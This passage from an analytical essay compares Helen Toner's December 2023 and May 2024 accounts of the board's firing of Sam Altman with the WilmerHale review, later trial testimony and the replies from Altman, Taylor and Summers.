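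Khosla's criticism partly overlaps with this. In an essay for The Information during the crisis, before Toner had given her side, he wrote that "fancy titles" such as hers at CSET could lead to "a false sense of understanding of the complex process of entrepreneurial innovation". He had money at stake, and his jibe ignores that she was appointed for her knowledge of AI policy. A director does not need to have founded a company to tell whether its chief executive is being honest with her. But someone who had run a large company might have foreseen that the employees would side with Altman, and insisted on preparing an explanation for them before the board fired him.

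## The May 2024 podcast account compared with the interview

Toner supplied much of the missing explanation on 28 May 2024, six months after the firing, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). Most of the podcast episode is about AI policy, and she spent only a few minutes discussing the board. She gave four examples of conduct by Altman that had led the directors to lose trust in him, whereas she had given none in the December interview.

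The show's host, Bilawal Sidhu, explained that Toner had been advised to keep quiet earlier because an internal investigation was still going on. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quoted a post in which Toner called the episode her first long interview since that investigation closed. She said she still could not share every example.

### What the WilmerHale review concluded

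WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced their conclusions in March 2024, together with Altman's return to the board. The lawyers found that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman had led to the firing. They found that worries about how safe and secure OpenAI's products were, or how fast it was developing them, had not caused it, and they also ruled out the company's finances and anything it had told investors, customers or partners. They also found that the board had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer its concerns.

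On the decision itself, they concluded that the board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding means only that the directors were not obliged to fire him. His conduct could still have justified dismissal, although his supporters could read the finding as an acquittal.

Toner's supporters could read too much into another WilmerHale finding, that the board's public statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The statement had accused Altman of a lack of candour. WilmerHale probably meant that this was the directors' real reason, not that the firm had checked each allegation and found it true.

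The full report might resolve both points, but OpenAI published only a summary, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024). Taylor told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old board "acted in good faith", which is more generous than anything in the written summary. He and Summers had overseen the review, and they had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had no obvious reason to flatter them, testified in 2025 that he knew of nothing to make him doubt their independence, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

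Toner and McCauley complained in The Economist in May 2024 that the report had stayed private. The complaint was fair, though their own board had given the public even less information in November 2023.

### The two accounts side by side

The table keeps what unnamed people told the Journal, in the text that Kanebridge News reprints, apart from what Toner said herself.

| Subject | Interview, December 2023 | Podcast, May 2024 | Status |
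|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the firing | Toner: lack of trust, not safety | Toner: the directors "just couldn't believe" Altman | Repeated |
| Examples | Toner gave none | ChatGPT, the Startup Fund, safety processes, the campaign against her | Added |
| The CSET paper | Unnamed people: Altman left a "misleading perception" of a colleague's view | Toner: Altman "started lying" to other directors | Changed |
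| The executives | Unnamed people: management sided with Altman | Toner: two executives had complained to the board about him | Added |
| Why staff backed Altman | Unnamed people: the directors had not expected it | Toner: a false choice, money, loyalty and fear | Added |

The Journal's wording about the paper had left open the possibility of an honest mistake. On the podcast, Toner herself made the more serious accusation that Altman lied, but she offered no new evidence for it.

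She also thought the press had "way overplayed" the paper itself. She said its substance had nothing to do with the firing, and that Altman's campaign against her came in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about dismissing him. Hetzner gave the paper a bigger part than she did, writing that matters came to a head after it. If her dates are right, the directors did not start discussing Altman's removal as revenge for his attempt to remove her.

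The timing she described raises a different problem. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a set of notes on the episode, asks why directors who had been considering the step for weeks were not better prepared, and why they acted just before a tender offer, in which employees could sell some of their shares. Toner said the board had been "very careful, very deliberate" about whom it told. That can be true of its secrecy even though, as WilmerHale found, its inquiry was incomplete.

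### Safety as the subject of an alleged untruth

One of Toner's new examples seems at first to contradict the interview, in which she said that safety was not the reason for the firing. On the podcast she said that Altman had several times given the board "inaccurate information" about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked.

The two statements are compatible. An airline's directors may be satisfied with its maintenance rules and still dismiss a chief executive who falsely tells them that inspections took place. Their complaint is that he misinformed them, in this case about safety, and not that they disagree with his safety policy.

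But safety still mattered. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight of the company were growing when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. The directors seem to have tolerated less from Altman because of what they thought OpenAI was about to build. "Not about safety" accurately describes the charge against him, but it leaves out why they took the charge so seriously.

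### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

The episode's most quoted line was "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Toner later repeated the claim under oath. In the video deposition that jurors saw in May 2026, she said, "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026).

Nobody seriously disputes that Altman didn't tell the board about ChatGPT's release beforehand, though "the board" here must mean the outside directors, since Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The dispute is over how much this matters. Taylor and Summers replied that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. Toner's own paper had given OpenAI much the same excuse for publishing so little about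 ChatGPT's safety. Sceptics who went through the podcast claim by claim in 2024 pointed out that she had not identified any rule or understanding that Altman broke by staying silent, and her reported testimony doesn't identify one either. The example shows that Altman told the outside directors little, but it doesn't show that he deceived them.

The OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million vehicle for investing in other companies, is a stronger example. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned it, even though he "constantly" presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. This mattered because OpenAI's rules restricted directors with a financial stake.

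OpenAI responded in February 2024 that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to get started, that the arrangement was always temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in it. He gave up ownership that spring. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an excerpt from her book about Altman and OpenAI. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a digest of the excerpt, says board members were surprised to learn who owned the fund and that Altman denied benefiting from it.

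Altman could therefore have been telling the truth about his finances and still have failed to disclose something the directors needed to know. He should have told them, because a director who owns a fund bearing the company's name has to let his colleagues judge whether it creates a conflict. The sceptics also doubted that he had "constantly" claimed to have no financial interest, because in public he usually made the narrower claim that he had no equity in OpenAI. Toner may have meant private remarks to the board, but she gave no example.

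### The GPT-4 safety approvals

The most serious new claim Toner made on the podcast, about safety processes, was also the least specific. She gave no dates or products, and in 2024 the sceptics reasonably said that the claim could be a big deal but that they had nothing to assess.

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that reviewed new models before release. According to Hagey's *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also failed to tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval.

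The GPT-4 claim is much better evidence than a general complaint about candour, because somebody could check it against a record. But Hagey relied on insiders, and Toner, who made the discovery, may have been one of them, so the book might not be independent of the podcast. Altman may also have said something false without lying, because he misunderstood what the joint board had approved or passed on a mistake by his staff.

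Altman's responsibility for the India test is less clear. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to launch it, but according to the more neutral digest, Microsoft ran the test and Altman's fault was not reporting it. The blogger had concluded long before that Altman deserved to be fired.

Another allegation concerns GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board, but the company's top lawyer denied saying so. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer put a version of this to Schizer, the governance expert, who answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was assuming the facts, however. Sutskever, who had put the allegation in his memo to the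 board, testified that "in hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it", and that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

### The two executives and Sutskever's memo

Toner's most striking new claim was that two executives had told the directors, mostly in October 2023, about their own experiences with Altman. They said they could not trust him and described a toxic atmosphere, using the phrase "psychological abuse". They did not think he was the right person to lead OpenAI to AGI, or that he would change if given feedback. They backed this up with screenshots. Toner said they had since tried to minimise what they had told the directors.

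Toner did not name them, but press reports had already pointed to Sutskever and Murati. Both had denied through lawyers that they approached the board about Altman, so in 2024 this looked like Toner's word against theirs. Murati had also denied trying to get him fired.

Sutskever testified in 2025 that when he wrote his memo for the outside directors, he thought the appropriate action was "Termination". The memo's first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever confirmed that this had been his view and that he had already told the outside directors so in conversation. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak, and he sent the board a similar one about Brockman. According to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*,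 Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever reached out to confide his concerns.

Murati's testimony supports part of Toner's account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports that she said Altman was "creating chaos", was sometimes deceptive with her and others, and would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite". This makes it hard to believe that Toner invented or greatly exaggerated the complaints. It does not establish that Murati wanted Altman gone, and she later worked for his return. The evidence for the phrase "psychological abuse" is still Toner's own account.

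The bigger difficulty is that much of the evidence came from one person. Toner spoke of two executives, but Sutskever admitted that much of his memo was secondhand, and most of it came from Murati. He testified that he had "fully believed the information that Mira was giving me". He now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

Some of the memo came from Sutskever's own experience, though. He testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. It is less clear whether Altman was lying, since a chief executive who wants to keep two rivals happy may promise both of them too much without planning to deceive either. The memo also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting the conditions that Dario Amodei had set while still at OpenAI, a criticism that did not concern honesty.

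McCauley's testimony broadens the case somewhat. The Mendocino Voice reported that she described "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and warnings from senior leaders, and "repeated crisis events" that she traced to Altman's behaviour. She also said the board was hearing that others in the company had begun to copy his dishonesty, though those accounts may again have come largely from Murati and Sutskever. Like Toner, she had voted to fire Altman and had reason to defend that decision.

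### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner ended her account by arguing that Altman had caused the same trouble elsewhere. Her clearest mistake was saying that Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he had run before OpenAI, had fired him and hushed it up.

Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator with his wife, Jessica Livingston, had already disputed in the Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that Altman was fired from the firm. He said that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'" because Altman had agreed immediately. After the podcast, he explained that Livingston had asked Altman to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. The Journal's reporters had given a harsher account, writing that the firm's leaders had lost faith in Altman and asked him to resign. Some readers think an ultimatum followed by a resignation amounts to a firing, but Toner, unlike Graham, was not there,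 and she presented a contested description as fact five months after he had disputed it in print.

Toner attributed the mistaken story to reporting "since November", but Sutskever had already told the directors in a memo before they voted that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out "for similar behaviors". Under questioning, Sutskever said he had heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Lightcap. He had not asked Lightcap about it.

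Toner also said that managers at Loopt, Altman's first company, had twice asked its board to fire him for "deceptive and chaotic behavior". She had no firsthand knowledge of this and was repeating a press report that relied on unnamed people recalling events from more than ten years earlier. Neither story is much use as evidence about what Altman told OpenAI's board.

### Why the staff backed Altman

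The near-unanimous letter from employees is the most obvious objection to Toner's portrait of Altman. She answered that people inside the company heard there were only two options: either Altman would return immediately with a new board of his choosing, or OpenAI would be destroyed. Some employees stood to make money in the tender offer, and others loved their teams or feared for their jobs. She said some had seen Altman retaliate against critics and were afraid to oppose him.

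The best support for this comes from Sutskever and Murati, who signed the letter even though both had told the board that Altman was dishonest. Sutskever said at the trial that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported.

It's much harder to say how many of the other signatories felt the same. The evidence of retaliation is mostly about Murati. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman responded to her criticism by bringing the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. That would be intimidating for an executive, but it is little evidence of what hundreds of engineers and researchers feared.

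Toner also left out the board's own part. The directors would not say why they had fired Altman, and at one meeting Murati and other executives gave them 30 minutes to explain or resign, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. thezvi reads Hagey as saying that they kept quiet largely to protect Murati as their source. They did not even explain the firing to Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". If those reports were accurate, the employees had heard Altman's version and no explanation from the board, and many of them could have backed him in good faith rather than out of greed or fear.

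### The replies from Altman, Taylor and Summers

The day after the podcast, Altman said he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection, but he did not rebut her examples one by one. That Thursday, Taylor and Summers replied at more length in The Economist to the essay Toner and McCauley had published there. They did not accept the former directors' claims, and wrote that WilmerHale had heard "ample input" from both women and had rejected the idea that a safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman.

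This only partly answers the podcast, because Toner's complaint was that Altman gave the board false information. Taylor and Summers responded to that complaint from their own experience, saying they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company. They were well placed to know, and they had seen the WilmerHale findings. But they were describing how Altman behaved after a board had fired him for a lack of candour, with new directors watching closely, and he may have become more careful.

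Two years later, Altman said in court that there had been "misunderstandings" and "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations.

Toner had anticipated this kind of answer. On the podcast she said that Altman could always find an innocuous-sounding explanation for any single incident, and in her deposition she described "a pattern of behavior, so no one single cause". The argument has some force, because a long run of misunderstandings that all leave the board knowing less than it should is more suspicious than a single one. It can also be unfair to Altman, since it lets her treat each innocent explanation as another sign of guilt. The pattern is stronger evidence when more of the incidents are well documented and come from different people. The GPT-4 approvals and the Startup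 Fund therefore count for more than additional pages of the memo would, because they do not depend on Murati's screenshots.
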